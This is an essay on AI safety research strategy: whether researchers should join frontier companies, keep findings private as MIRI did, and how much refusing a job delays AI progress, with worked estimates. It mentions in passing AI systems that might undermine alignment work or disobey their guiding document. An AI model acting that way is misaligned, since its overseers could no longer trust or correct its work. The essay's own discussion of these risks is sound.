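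A related argument is that a job can be worth taking for the skills even if it adds to capabilities. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' collection of anonymous advice estimated that one more person would add roughly a six-thousandth to the field's work, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. The contributor thought that what the person learned would likely benefit safety much more than the added work would harm it.

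The fraction probably understates the harm of working at a frontier company, because it gives all 6,000 authors equal weight, and the few who build the most capable models do more than most to bring dangerous AI closer. The contributor gives no figure for the benefit, so the comparison is partly a guess. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in the argument but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It generally advises people to learn the same skills elsewhere if they can.

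The argument also assumes that there will be time to use the skills. Someone who spends four years learning to train large models before moving to safety will be too late if dangerous AI arrives in three. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, which cites works from 2026, tells staff at frontier companies that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". It gives two former OpenAI employees as examples: Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. Both are hand-picked successes, and both did the work they are cited for after leaving OpenAI, so they are better evidence for spending some time inside a company than for staying there.

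### A harmful company and a useful employee

Karnofsky argues mostly about what a company can do. Carlsmith starts with that too, but he also asks whether a person can do good at a company that does harm.

He lists good things that a frontier company is unusually well placed to do, and that he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do. Such a company can set an example for the industry, study alignment on the newest models and share the results, and show the public how models misbehave. It can push for sensible regulation, including pauses. At the right moment, it can use its AI systems for alignment research on a large scale, or raise the alarm. He weighs these benefits against the company's part in speeding up the race and in building something dangerous, and concludes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. He feels worse about the present industry when he imagines it without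 Anthropic.

Carlsmith points out in his footnotes that this comparison is harder to make than it sounds, because it requires imagining what Anthropic's employees would be doing if the company didn't exist. Some would be doing safety research at non-profits, in government or at other companies. Anthropic has attracted so many of the people who worry about AI that this concentration is itself one of the arguments against the company. Carlsmith says he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be.

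But he doesn't think his decision depends on it. He pictures an organisation as a vector, a mathematical quantity with a size and a direction. An employee mostly adds to the size, so a good one takes the company further in the direction it was already going. As a first approximation, then, someone who works for a harmful organisation does harm.

Some algebra shows when that approximation fails. Let *V* be the company's total effect on the world, *s* the fraction by which one employee strengthens the company, and *d* the direct effect of her own work. Her contribution is then *sV* + *d*. Suppose the company does 1,000 units of harm and she makes it stronger by one part in 10,000. She adds a tenth of a unit of harm by strengthening it. If she sells subscriptions, *d* is close to zero and she does harm overall. If she prevents half a unit of harm by making it harder for criminals to steal the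 model, she does good overall, even though the company is harmful.

The fraction *s* can be larger than her share of the payroll. A respected safety researcher may attract other recruits or reassure customers, which strengthens parts of the company she never works in. *d* is easy to overestimate, since people like to think well of their own projects. Carlsmith says that people have to make this judgement case by case and allow for bias.

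He supports the exception with examples of people he knows. Several work on safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and he believes they are right to be there. At Anthropic, he names Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez. These examples rest on his considered intuition, so they are limited evidence that he is right. Besides judging the consequences, he thinks that neither duty nor a more sophisticated decision theory forbids these people's work, though he doesn't argue this in detail.

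### Which jobs and which companies

80,000 Hours applies much the same idea to particular jobs. It decided to revise its review in May 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about working for frontier companies, and because it wanted to explain why some people should still do so. The version online in September 2026 gives August 2024 as the date of the last substantial update but includes a few details from 2025.

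One argument for working inside AI companies applies to four kinds of work: technical safety research, some research and advocacy on AI governance, designing the company's policies for releasing models safely, and information security. The argument is that these jobs can lower the risk from AI even at a company that raises it overall. Security is the clearest example, because it is better that thieves not get a powerful model, even if its owner is irresponsible.

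It warns against most other jobs, including research and engineering to make models more powerful. It also warns against product design, marketing, sales, fundraising, communications and human resources, because these make the company more successful and so help it build the next model sooner. It says people should avoid such jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. Some jobs within these categories are exceptions. For example, someone in operations who helps a safety team work with the rest of the company may do a lot of good.

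The general rule is to avoid work if one of its main effects is to speed up progress towards AI that could transform the world. 80,000 Hours calls this rule pretty reasonable as long as nobody knows how to build such AI safely, but says it isn't always decisive. Deciding which effects are "main" takes a lot of judgement. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research lowers the risk on balance, even when it also speeds up AI progress. Researchers who refuse such work would say this guess is the point in dispute.

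A job can also change after someone accepts it, and 80,000 Hours advises employees to notice when their work no longer has the effect they wanted and to be ready to leave. It has also heard of companies that encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try out for other positions during hiring. It says hoping to change a company's culture shouldn't be a large part of anyone's reason for joining.

The choice of company matters as well. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that perhaps eight or nine in every ten talented people who care about safety should go to the most responsible company they can find. They will probably do better work among people who share their aims, and if most of them went to the worst companies, those companies would gain a recruiting advantage from being bad. A worried researcher might instead join the most reckless developer because nobody else there will speak up, which Karnofsky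 thought made sense for the other one or two in ten. He added that when a company's safety staff leave, it tends to move capabilities staff into safety, so a newcomer who does safety work at a reckless company may just free somebody else to go back to building models.

### What Carlsmith concedes

Carlsmith accepts most of the premises of researchers who refuse to do this work. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thinks that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing such a catastrophe or playing an important part in it, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone.

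He also doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising one he could find, and doing so made him more pessimistic. The plan amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. Those systems would be less capable than a superintelligence, but people would find it harder and harder to check their work, and some of the systems might be trying to undermine it. They would have to make rapid progress in a new science in which researchers can't learn from the most serious failures, because nobody would survive them. He says that neither medical nor economic benefits currently justify the risk, and that the only workable excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else would do it otherwise.

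One reader commented that Carlsmith's post reads like a full justification for not taking the job. The reader thought the post's replies to the objections were weaker than the objections themselves, and that Carlsmith could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty.

A high risk of catastrophe doesn't by itself refute Carlsmith. Suppose the chance of catastrophe without Anthropic would be 20%, all of it from other developers. With Anthropic in the race, the others might copy its safety measures and account for only 15 percentage points, while Anthropic adds 4 of its own. The total is then 19%, so the company has lowered the risk, even though a 4% chance of ending the world is high by ordinary standards. But if its example lowers the others' share only to 17 points, the total is 21% and the company has made things worse. A person who believes the risk is high can therefore consistently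 join if she has some reason to think the first set of figures is closer to the truth. Nobody can measure the difference between them, and Carlsmith relies on his overall impression.

He also gives reason to doubt that Anthropic would take some of the good actions he lists. He says he is wary of any story in which it does the right thing at great commercial cost, and he wishes he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if that became the right choice. Raising the alarm, supporting a pause and moving the whole company to alignment research could all be very expensive. Without them, the case depends mostly on cheaper actions, such as publishing research and demonstrating how models misbehave. Anthropic's reported delay in training one model is a little encouraging, but the account comes from the company itself, and a delay costs much less than leaving the race.

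The lack of a plan is a bigger problem for the particular job Carlsmith took. He joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should think and behave. As he acknowledges, most of the danger may come from models that disobey such a document, and a better document does nothing about those. He replies that a model might also cause a catastrophe by following badly chosen instructions. The line between obeying and disobeying may also be blurred, and the document's wording could affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. These are good reasons for somebody to do the work, but they probably concern the smaller part of the risk that worries him most.

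His concessions also make capability restraint look like the more important cause. Capability restraint means slowing or halting the development of more capable AI, above all by agreement or law, and he calls it the clear solution in principle. His reasons for not working on it full time are that restraint mostly buys time for safety research, which somebody then has to do, and that people inside a company can advance restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. These reasons support having some people inside, but whether he should be one of them depends on what else he could have done, and he chose not to explain his thinking about that in public. He claims only that Anthropic might be the best place for him, and that this is plausible enough to be worth trying.

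That modest claim holds despite his concessions. Anyone who wants to rely on it has to make the comparison he left out, for their own skills and alternatives.

Karnofsky is even more doubtful about any one person's effect. He thinks an individual's work on AI safety is only slightly more likely to help than to harm, counting its effects on the very long-term future. Better alignment might, for instance, give people false confidence or help a small group seize power. He is hopeful about the field as a whole because, when many people each have slightly better than even odds, their mistakes partly cancel out. But mistakes cancel only if people make different ones. If eight or nine in ten of those who join go to whichever company looks most responsible, and most of them pick the same one, they will largely share the same mistakes.

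## The case for doing the research but keeping it private

A researcher who worries about speeding up AI can keep studying alignment but tell only a few people what she finds. Supporters of this approach think that most of the danger comes from results spreading. If she publishes a discovery, every developer can use it to build a more powerful model, whereas no company can if only five careful people know about it.

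Doing the research privately appeals to people who think some alignment research has to be done in sequence and can't be hurried later. They want to start that research now without shortening the time left to finish it.

### MIRI's policy of not publishing

The best-known attempt came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment theory non-profit in Berkeley. In November 2018, its executive director at the time, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that most of MIRI's results would now stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Other AI researchers published by default and withheld results only if they had a reason to. MIRI was the first research organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group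 goes radio silent*.

The policy makes more sense given MIRI's goal, which Soares calls deconfusion. He means learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He says his thoughts about infinity were muddled when he was ten, as were those of the best mathematicians in 1700. Later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts that any student can now learn. Soares thinks people are still muddled about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal, and that they therefore can't state the alignment problem precisely.

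He uses two comparisons from mathematics to show why a clearer concept might or might not be dangerous. The harmless case resembles interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and upper bound instead of a single number. If a quantity lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The user learns how large the error could be, but the computer runs no faster. If MIRI's insights are like this, it should spread them as widely as possible.

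In the dangerous case, an insight resembles probability theory. A programmer can build software that recognises cats without thinking much about probability, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. An insight of this sort could open new lines of capability research, and publishing it might do more harm than good. Soares considers both cases plausible and says it is very hard to know what ideas an insight might lead to five or ten years later. Keeping a result private leaves MIRI free to publish it later, which matters because publication can't be undone.

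Soares also gives reasons related to productivity. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas that might help capabilities, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Early ideas were also hard to explain and of little use to outsiders. He compares them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most physicists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the contents into a few equations.

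These reasons don't all support the same policy. If researchers think better without an audience, they could work in private for a year and then publish. Only the danger to the world justifies holding a finished result back for much longer. The evidence that privacy helps people think is thin, since it consists of reports from MIRI's own staff. Soares said he was describing his thinking, not offering an argument that should move any rational person to do the same.

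He also noted that spillover matters less if advanced AI is close. If existing methods are nearly enough to build it, a new theoretical insight has little time to influence capabilities, and most of its effect will be on the safety of existing systems. MIRI chose secrecy partly because its staff disagreed about timelines and wanted a policy that would also be safe if timelines were long. People who now expect dangerous AI within a few years therefore have less reason to keep this sort of theory secret than MIRI had in 2018, though this doesn't apply to findings that would help engineers immediately.

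### Closing interpretability research later

In 2023 Soares made a similar proposal about interpretability research. He supported the research even though most people in the field worked openly and outside MIRI. But he asked researchers to keep their work closed insofar as it gave them an understanding that could significantly advance capabilities. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment* quotes him and treats the request as a sign that safety researchers had become too afraid of speeding up AI.

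His proposal was milder, however. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that closing it would slow growth he thought important. He also wanted people to worry first about research meant only to advance capabilities. But he expected interpretability to produce serious capability gains before it produced enough safety, so researchers would have to go private at some point. He suggested that they form a network across organisations, share freely inside it and commit not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

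Interpretability could help capabilities because an engineer who knows why a model fails at a task has a better idea of how to fix it. The usual examples are two language model designs from researchers at Stanford. Interpretability research had identified a mechanism called an induction head, which detects that a word appeared earlier in a text and predicts that what followed it then will follow it again. Fu, Dao and colleagues used a small test of this ability in 2022 when they designed an architecture called H3. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues used similar tests in 2023 to design an architecture called Hyena. They reported that Hyena matched the quality of a transformer, the standard design, while using 20% less computing power to train on passages of about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

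This shows that interpretability can suggest useful tests to model designers, but it isn't evidence of a large effect on the field. The Hyena result came from models far smaller than the leading ones, and the designers might have reached the same ideas by trial and error, which is how machine learning has made much of its progress. But trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, so companies may rely more on understanding how models work.

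In practice, it is hard to know when to close the network. One contributor to the 80,000 Hours collection, who generally opposes capability work, warns that teams who promise to go private when it matters tend to publish clues first and stop only when it is too late. The contributor thinks better of a team that already refuses to publish. An interpretability group that keeps publishing until it finds something powerful will already have shown its competitors where to look.

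Closing interpretability research early would hold the field back if it makes progress mainly by improving tools. Software for looking inside models gets better when thousands of people use it, report faults and add features, and a closed group of thirty would never find most of those faults. Secrecy would do less harm if the field mainly produces results that, like theorems, can be kept private until someone needs them. Whether Soares's proposal is wise depends partly on which kind of progress is more common. Interpretability probably involves both, so researchers could publish tools and hold back particular findings about how to improve a model.

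Membership is also a problem because many interpretability researchers work at frontier companies. They might sincerely promise not to use a finding for capabilities, but they share offices and sometimes managers with people whose job is to do that. Without them, the network would lose much of the field's talent and its access to the newest models, but including them would make its secrecy depend on their ability to keep findings from their employers.

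### The dispute over human feedback

How much safety research needs to be kept private depends on how often it advances capabilities and by how much. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the most debated case, partly because of how the method works.

The method depends on a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The scores have to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

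1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If they choose it only half the time, training moves the two scores closer together.

When researchers train the language model to earn higher scores, they usually subtract a penalty from the score if the model becomes much more likely than the original to write a particular answer. Without the penalty, the model might start writing strange text that the reward model scores too highly. Because the scores reflect what people want from a model, the same training helps with both alignment and sales.

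Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and still defends that choice. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he says that researchers can't get far on harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solution and seen where it fails. Several more ambitious proposals use the same components. In one of them, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and researchers still have to train the systems on the judge's verdicts. He also thinks that a safety field that avoided everything useful would end up with nobody who knew how to make an idea work in practice.

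He acknowledges that there was spillover. He makes what he calls a wild guess that his work in those years put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He estimates that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thinks losing a few days did little harm, because so little work on reducing the danger was happening per week in 2018.

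A critic in the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the harm was far greater. The critic believed that training on human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3, which mostly interested specialists, and ChatGPT, which set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic guessed that ChatGPT alone had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Hardly any other company had built its own version of the method between the two releases, which suggested that it wouldn't have happened anyway.

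Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free-standing chat assistant that anyone could easily try, at a time when the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed the progress by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He also thought the team that built ChatGPT would have arrived at human feedback, or something equally good, without him.

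Christiano and the critic disagree mostly about how much one invention matters in a fast-moving field. Christiano told the critic that he tends to credit underlying trends where the critic credits particular events. Nobody can rerun the years from 2017 to 2022 without the early work on human feedback, so the size of its effect will stay uncertain. But the critic rightly noticed that some defenders of the method had said both that their work made a real difference to safety and that somebody else would soon have done it. If the second claim is true, the benefit to safety shrinks along with the harm. Defenders can answer this only by showing that getting the method earlier helped alignment more than it helped business.

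Secrecy also probably wouldn't have prevented the harm in this case. Suppose OpenAI had never published a paper on human feedback but had still released ChatGPT. Its rivals would have seen that a helpful chatbot was possible and that millions of people wanted one, and they already employed people who could work out the method. Keeping a method private won't slow the field much unless its owner also refrains from selling a product that demonstrates what the method can do. A non-profit can easily do that, but a company that has to pay for its next model usually can't.

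### What safety tests measure

Ren, Basart and colleagues compared models on many tests at once in a 2024 study of what they called safetywashing, or presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

They collected the results of dozens of language models on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, and combined each model's results into one capability score, using a weighted sum that captured as much of the variation between models as possible. Then they ranked the models by this score and by their results on tests that researchers use to measure safety, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 would mean that a more capable model always scored as safer, and −1 would mean that it always scored as less safe.

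Scores on many of the safety tests, including a popular test of truthfulness and one of moral judgement, correlated strongly with general capability. Scores on others, such as tests of social bias and of harmful conduct in text-based games, correlated weakly or negatively. More capable models scored higher on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where a lower score is safer.

The study shows that more capable models often get better safety scores without any safety research. It doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable, though it is easy to misread as evidence of that spillover. A team that raises a model's truthfulness score may have found a new way to make the model honest, or it may have made the model better informed, which is capability work even if the team calls it safety research. Before deciding what to publish, researchers can therefore check whether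 their method improves a safety score more than it improves general capability. If it doesn't, the case for calling it safety research is weak.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* found that the pattern still held in 2026 for several measures of alignment. But these measures mostly test behaviour that people can already check, so they may provide little evidence about systems whose work people can't check.

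The separation is hardest to maintain if AI systems do much of the alignment research themselves, as OpenAI and Anthropic hope. These systems must be able to propose experiments, write and run the code, and interpret the results before they can start. They could use the same skills to make models more powerful, and probably more easily, because an engineer can measure whether a model has become more capable but often can't tell whether it has become more trustworthy.

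Keeping papers private would do little to limit this kind of spillover, because the dangerous part is the model itself. A small organisation could use a company's model for its research and keep the findings secret, but it would have to trust the company with the questions it asks the model.

### A test for a single project

Another 80,000 Hours contributor thinks it is roughly right on average that capabilities work is bad because it brings dangerous AI closer, but that this rule is too simple to be much use in judging individual projects. Whether a project looks like capabilities work at a glance is little evidence of whether it is good. The contributor suggests asking instead whether the work removes an obstacle to general AI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and how the researchers will use or disclose what they find.

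The work most likely to remove such an obstacle makes it cheaper to train large models that understand the world. This includes better architectures and training algorithms, lower-precision arithmetic, and faster hardware. A technique might matter less if it only suits this year's chips, or if several other groups are about to find it. The contributor thinks that most academic machine learning isn't this kind of work, and that students shouldn't worry about their projects at all, because very few student projects end up mattering.

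The same discovery can do different amounts of harm depending on who learns of it. Suppose a researcher who studies how models learn to deceive also finds a way to train them with a tenth less computing power. If she publishes both findings, every developer can train a slightly larger model for the same money. If she publishes only the work on deception, safety researchers lose little and other developers gain nothing from the training method. But if the work on deception doesn't make sense without the training method, she faces a dilemma that a rule against capability work wouldn't resolve.

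The contributor thinks work on these obstacles is probably harmful when researchers publish it, though not obviously so. In the contributor's view, researchers should avoid it unless it clearly helps alignment or they take careful steps to limit the harm, and a chance to learn or advance a career isn't a good enough reason to do it. Researchers whose alignment project also touches an obstacle should discuss it with others first. The contributor expects that most of these discussions should end with going ahead, because one project that isn't trying to speed up AI adds very little to the many that are.

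That last piece of advice is more permissive than it appears. It relies on each project having a small effect, which is true of most research but not of the rare finding that changes a field, and nobody can reliably recognise that finding in advance. The same uncertainty led Soares to keep almost everything private. A researcher who follows the test will publish more than MIRI did and will occasionally regret publishing a result.

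The strictest contributor on publication would make fewer exceptions, writing, "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting." This contributor applies the rule to far more than papers, objecting even to drawing attention to a technique or making AI companies look profitable. The rule is still less demanding than refusing capabilities work altogether, because someone could follow it while working on capabilities every day, provided the employer stayed behind the frontier and kept quiet.

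At the other end, a contributor who is open to capability-relevant jobs considers the line between safety and capabilities too blurred to guide most decisions. Work on interpretability or reliability could advance either one. This contributor praises companies that try to do and publish more safety work than capability work, but expects that people outside the safety field will eventually have to absorb and apply its important findings, which they can't do if those findings stay private.

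### What secrecy costs

MIRI expected its policy to have significant drawbacks. Soares predicted that MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, judge applicants and raise money, because outsiders would see less of its work. He also expected other researchers to learn less from MIRI and to give it fewer useful comments. The longer MIRI kept a result private, he warned, the more likely someone else was to waste time rediscovering it. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

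When MIRI announced the policy, Axios quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, as saying that the step would be useful if only because it would show others what such a policy leads to. OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) provides some evidence of what MIRI's policy led to. Kwa worked on a MIRI project from September 2022 to September 2023, at first full-time and later for about a quarter of his time.

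Kwa's team set out to understand why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations when its alignment didn't. Soares advised the group, usually for about four hours a day, one week in every six. Kwa was disappointed with what the team produced. They often worked on an idea for days or months, then dropped it after finding it intractable or irrelevant.

Secrecy made this worse. Soares didn't tell the team most of his detailed ideas about how intelligence works, because they were close to insights about capabilities. He thought a good team could manage without them, and that this team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing. Members needed his approval to share the ideas he did tell them outside the group, though they could use their own judgement about sharing theirs.

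In practice the team couldn't separate the two. Kwa says the whole point of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, so almost any idea they had might owe something to him. They would have had to trace where each idea came from before sharing it with an outsider, so they mostly told outsiders nothing. Soares later said that he had meant the agreement to rely on the judgement of Vivek Hebbar, another member of the team, and that perhaps not everyone had known this. If so, the team was more secretive than its adviser had asked it to be. This can easily happen when people think sharing too much could be catastrophic and overlook the harm of sharing too little.

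Late in the project, the team described its work to an outside researcher, who pointed out so many problems that Kwa says he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. Having that conversation earlier might have saved him months. The loss of outside criticism is the drawback that people who favour secrecy are most likely to underestimate, because a closed group can't easily tell which of its assumptions an outsider would find odd.

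Kwa thinks the team was too cautious and should have shared more. Its members had feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread from them to other safety researchers and then to OpenAI. Kwa later estimated, very roughly, a 15% chance that this way of thinking was useful for capabilities and, if it was, a 15% to 50% chance that it would spread, depending on how freely the team talked. Together, these estimates give a risk of about 2% to 7.5%. During the project, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would have tripled the risk.

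Even the lower figures could justify silence if the benefit of sharing were small enough. Suppose talking freely would raise the team's chance of an important alignment result by one percentage point and the chance of an equally important capability gain by five. The team should then keep quiet, but it should talk if the true figure for the capability gain is half a point. Kwa admits it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance in such matters, so a calculation like this can support almost any policy.

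He suggests a simpler approach for similar projects, working openly until the results start to look impressive and then going private. This assumes a breakthrough is unlikely to arrive all at once, which seems right for a team of beginners. The approach contradicts the warning about trails of published clues only if the early work contains clues worth following.

Kwa's account isn't a clean test of secrecy. The team was inexperienced, the topic was exceptionally hard, and he puts much of the blame on poor communication. Soares, who commented after the dialogue was written, said he had been reluctant to give the project much of his time and had agreed to occasional help as a grudging compromise. Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023, thought that the rules on sharing were basically reasonable and that he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. But he agreed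 that the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Soares had predicted that secrecy would make MIRI as a whole faster, but no team member in Bird Concept and colleagues' dialogue credits it with making the team faster.

Some critics think that fear of spillover does more damage by stopping research from being done than by keeping it unpublished. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that working out how to align a general AI requires learning a good deal about how to build one, so a researcher who avoids every topic that might help capabilities will avoid most of the topics that could lead to a solution. The essay describes the field as "becoming paralyzed", with people dropping or hiding promising ideas to gain what it considers a minor delay. Its evidence is mostly advice from prominent figures. It doesn't show how many researchers followed that advice or what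 they gave up, so the paralysis may be less common than it claims.

Soares had started from a similar belief, that researchers were avoiding ideas close to capabilities and that the best ideas might be among them. He proposed that they work in private, so that they could pursue an idea first and decide later whether to share it. This partly answers the essay's complaint. It protects researchers' freedom to think, but they lose the criticism and collaboration that might show whether their thinking is any good.

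A reader of the essay described a middle course, in which he keeps an idea to himself if it would be important if true and anyone building general AI would have to discover it anyway. Once somebody else publishes the idea, he can openly discuss whatever he has built on it. He decides case by case, finds this stressful, and says he will never know whether he was right. The method works best when the idea helps capabilities a lot and alignment only a little. If alignment researchers also need the idea, keeping it private delays their work for just as long.

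If a private result turns out to matter, it must eventually reach the people building the dangerous system. Soares recognised this and said MIRI might share its work early with a project committed to the common good and careful about security. But engineers need time to test an unfamiliar method and adapt it to their models. If several companies are close to building the first dangerous system, the researcher may have to give her result to all of them at once, including those she trusts least.

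## Whether a refusal changes what gets built

A researcher who turns down a job at a frontier AI company slows the company only if nobody else does the same work. Many people apply for these jobs, so researchers often argue that one person's refusal makes no real difference.

80,000 Hours thinks this argument is weak, and two of its reasons are factual. A company normally offers a post to the candidate it expects to be best, so an offer is some evidence that she would do the work better than the next person on the list. High salaries and quick hiring also suggest that the companies can't find enough good people. In that case an extra researcher adds to the total amount of work and doesn't just displace somebody. The charity adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor in a decision. (It also thinks there is a moral case against doing harmful work that someone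 else would do anyway, but that is separate from whether a refusal has any effect.)

The first reason supports only a small difference, because hiring is imprecise and the second-best of several hundred applicants is probably very good. Salaries are harder to interpret. When a company pays a fortune to hire a researcher away from a rival, it gains whatever the rival loses, so both companies can value her highly even if her move adds little to the industry's total progress.

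The same reasoning weakens the claim that she is replaceable. If a company fills her post with someone from a rival, the rival has a vacancy, which it may fill from a third company. The industry recovers the lost work only when someone joins from outside, so a large number of applicants matters less if most already work at frontier companies.

Some employees are also much harder to replace than others, and a company can badly need a few dozen people while wanting thousands of others to leave. Astral Codex Ten's autumn 2026 essay *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* describes good AI researchers as worth tens of millions of dollars each and nearly irreplaceable. In October 2026 Microsoft offered buyouts to around 66,000 staff while expanding its AI business, according to Mint's *Microsoft buyouts*.

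Her replacement may also care less about safety than she does. The writer Scott Alexander and the blogger thezvi debate this concern in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a strategy of asking worried staff to quit regardless of what rival companies do. Alexander supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. Without one, he argues, survival may depend on having people inside the companies who take alignment seriously, and a campaign of resignations would remove them. Thezvi agrees that this would be true if every worried employee left, but he thinks one more departure could either help or hurt, because people who quit and raise the alarm make a pause more likely.

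### An illustrative calculation

A rough model shows which of these uncertainties matter most. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose 2,000 researchers do all the work that makes frontier models more capable, and one of them refuses. Suppose also that someone from outside the group has a 0.8 chance of filling the post and would be 0.9 times as productive. On average, the replacement does 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of a researcher's work, so the refusal removes 0.28.

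Doubling the staff probably wouldn't double the progress, since researchers share computing power and sometimes duplicate each other's work. If progress grows with the square root of staff, losing a small fraction of the staff slows progress by about half that fraction. Here the fraction is 0.28/2,000, and half of it is 0.00007. Over a year of 525,600 minutes, that puts the field about 37 minutes behind where it would have been.

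Now suppose 500 of the 2,000 refuse. The companies have to go much further down their hiring lists and leave more posts empty, so each refusal removes 0.6 of a researcher's work. The field loses the work of 300 researchers, leaving 1,700. The square root of 1,700/2,000 is about 0.922, so the field makes 92.2% of the progress it would have made and ends the year about 28 days behind.

If each of the 500 delayed the field only as much as a lone refuser would, the total delay would be just 13 days. Nearly all of the difference comes from assuming that replacements run out. A researcher who judges the effect of refusing as if she were the only one will therefore underestimate what she could do as part of a large group.

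We are only guessing that progress grows with the square root of staff. If progress depended mainly on computing power, extra staff would matter less, and we could use a fifth root instead. If researchers were the main limit, progress might be proportional to staff.

| How progress grows with staff | Delay if one refuses | Delay if 500 refuse |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 74 minutes | 55 days |
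| Square root | 37 minutes | 28 days |
| Fifth root | 15 minutes | 12 days |

The refill rate matters about as much. If nobody from outside fills the single post, the delay under the square-root assumption rises from 37 minutes to a little over two hours. If an equally good person always fills it, there is no delay. Exceptional researchers change the result more than either assumption does. Suppose one person does the work of 20 average researchers, and the company can expect her replacement to do the work of only 4. Her refusal then delays the field by about a day and a half, nearly 60 times as long as in the original example.

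These delays also stop growing once the companies have trained enough new people. If replacing the 500 takes a year, the field stays 28 days behind.

A month's delay from losing a quarter of the field fits Holden Karnofsky's expectation that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shares his fears left. But the model leaves out bargaining. If all 500 left the same company, it would fall weeks behind rivals that kept their staff. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that he expected significantly riskier models every couple of weeks at the current pace. A company in such a race might agree to many safety demands to avoid losing a month, so a credible threat to leave could have a larger effect than leaving.

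The model also assumes that progress at one company doesn't affect the others. 80,000 Hours points out that such progress might speed up the others, through leaks, shared insights or fear of losing the race. It could also slow them down, because companies compete for the same investment, chips and staff.

### How much a day of delay is worth

A researcher can justify refusing a job that only advances capabilities if she believes that delay is good. If the job would also let her do safety research, she has to weigh the benefit of delay against the research she would give up.

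Suppose she is offered a post in which she would do an average safety researcher's work but also, on a pessimistic assumption about spillover, speed up capabilities as much as one of the 2,000. If there are 1,000 safety researchers in the world and their progress also grows with the square root of their number, her work adds 1/2,000 to what they achieve in a year. That equals about 4.4 hours of the whole field's work, while refusing the post gives the field an extra 37 minutes.

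If nobody would replace her in the safety post, a day of delay must therefore be worth about seven days of the field's ordinary work for refusal to be the better choice. If the post is as easy to refill as the capability posts, she also adds only 0.28 of a researcher there, and the threshold drops to two days. With a tenth as much spillover, the thresholds rise to 71 and 20 days.

Someone who thinks alignment research is mostly serial could defend a figure of seven, because an additional colleague would do little to speed it up. A figure of 71 is harder to defend, because few people believe that extra safety researchers are nearly useless. Delay is therefore a fairly good reason to refuse work that would advance capabilities a lot, but a poor reason to refuse safety work that would advance them only a little.

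What she does after refusing can matter more than the delay. Suppose she does safety research at a non-profit, where her work is 80% as useful, and the company gives her post to someone new to safety work. Total safety work goes up, even before counting the 37 minutes. But if the company hires her replacement from another safety organisation, the total goes down slightly, because her work is less useful and nobody new has entered the field. 80,000 Hours says safety posts at these companies can be very hard to fill, which makes the second outcome more likely.

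A day of delay may be worth more now than it was a few years ago. Paul Christiano thought the days the world had lost because of him mattered little, because so few people were working on the danger in 2018. A commenter quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* used to think that slowing down was pointless, and that a year's pause after GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and he now thinks six more months might decide the outcome.

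### When AI does more of the research

If AI systems take over much of the research, companies will be able to fill some vacancies with more computing power. If an AI always filled the empty post in the example and was 90% as productive as the person who refused, the delay would fall from 37 minutes to 13. If human staff mattered less to progress, so that output grew only with the tenth root of their number, 500 refusals at the original replacement rates would delay the field by 6 days instead of 28.

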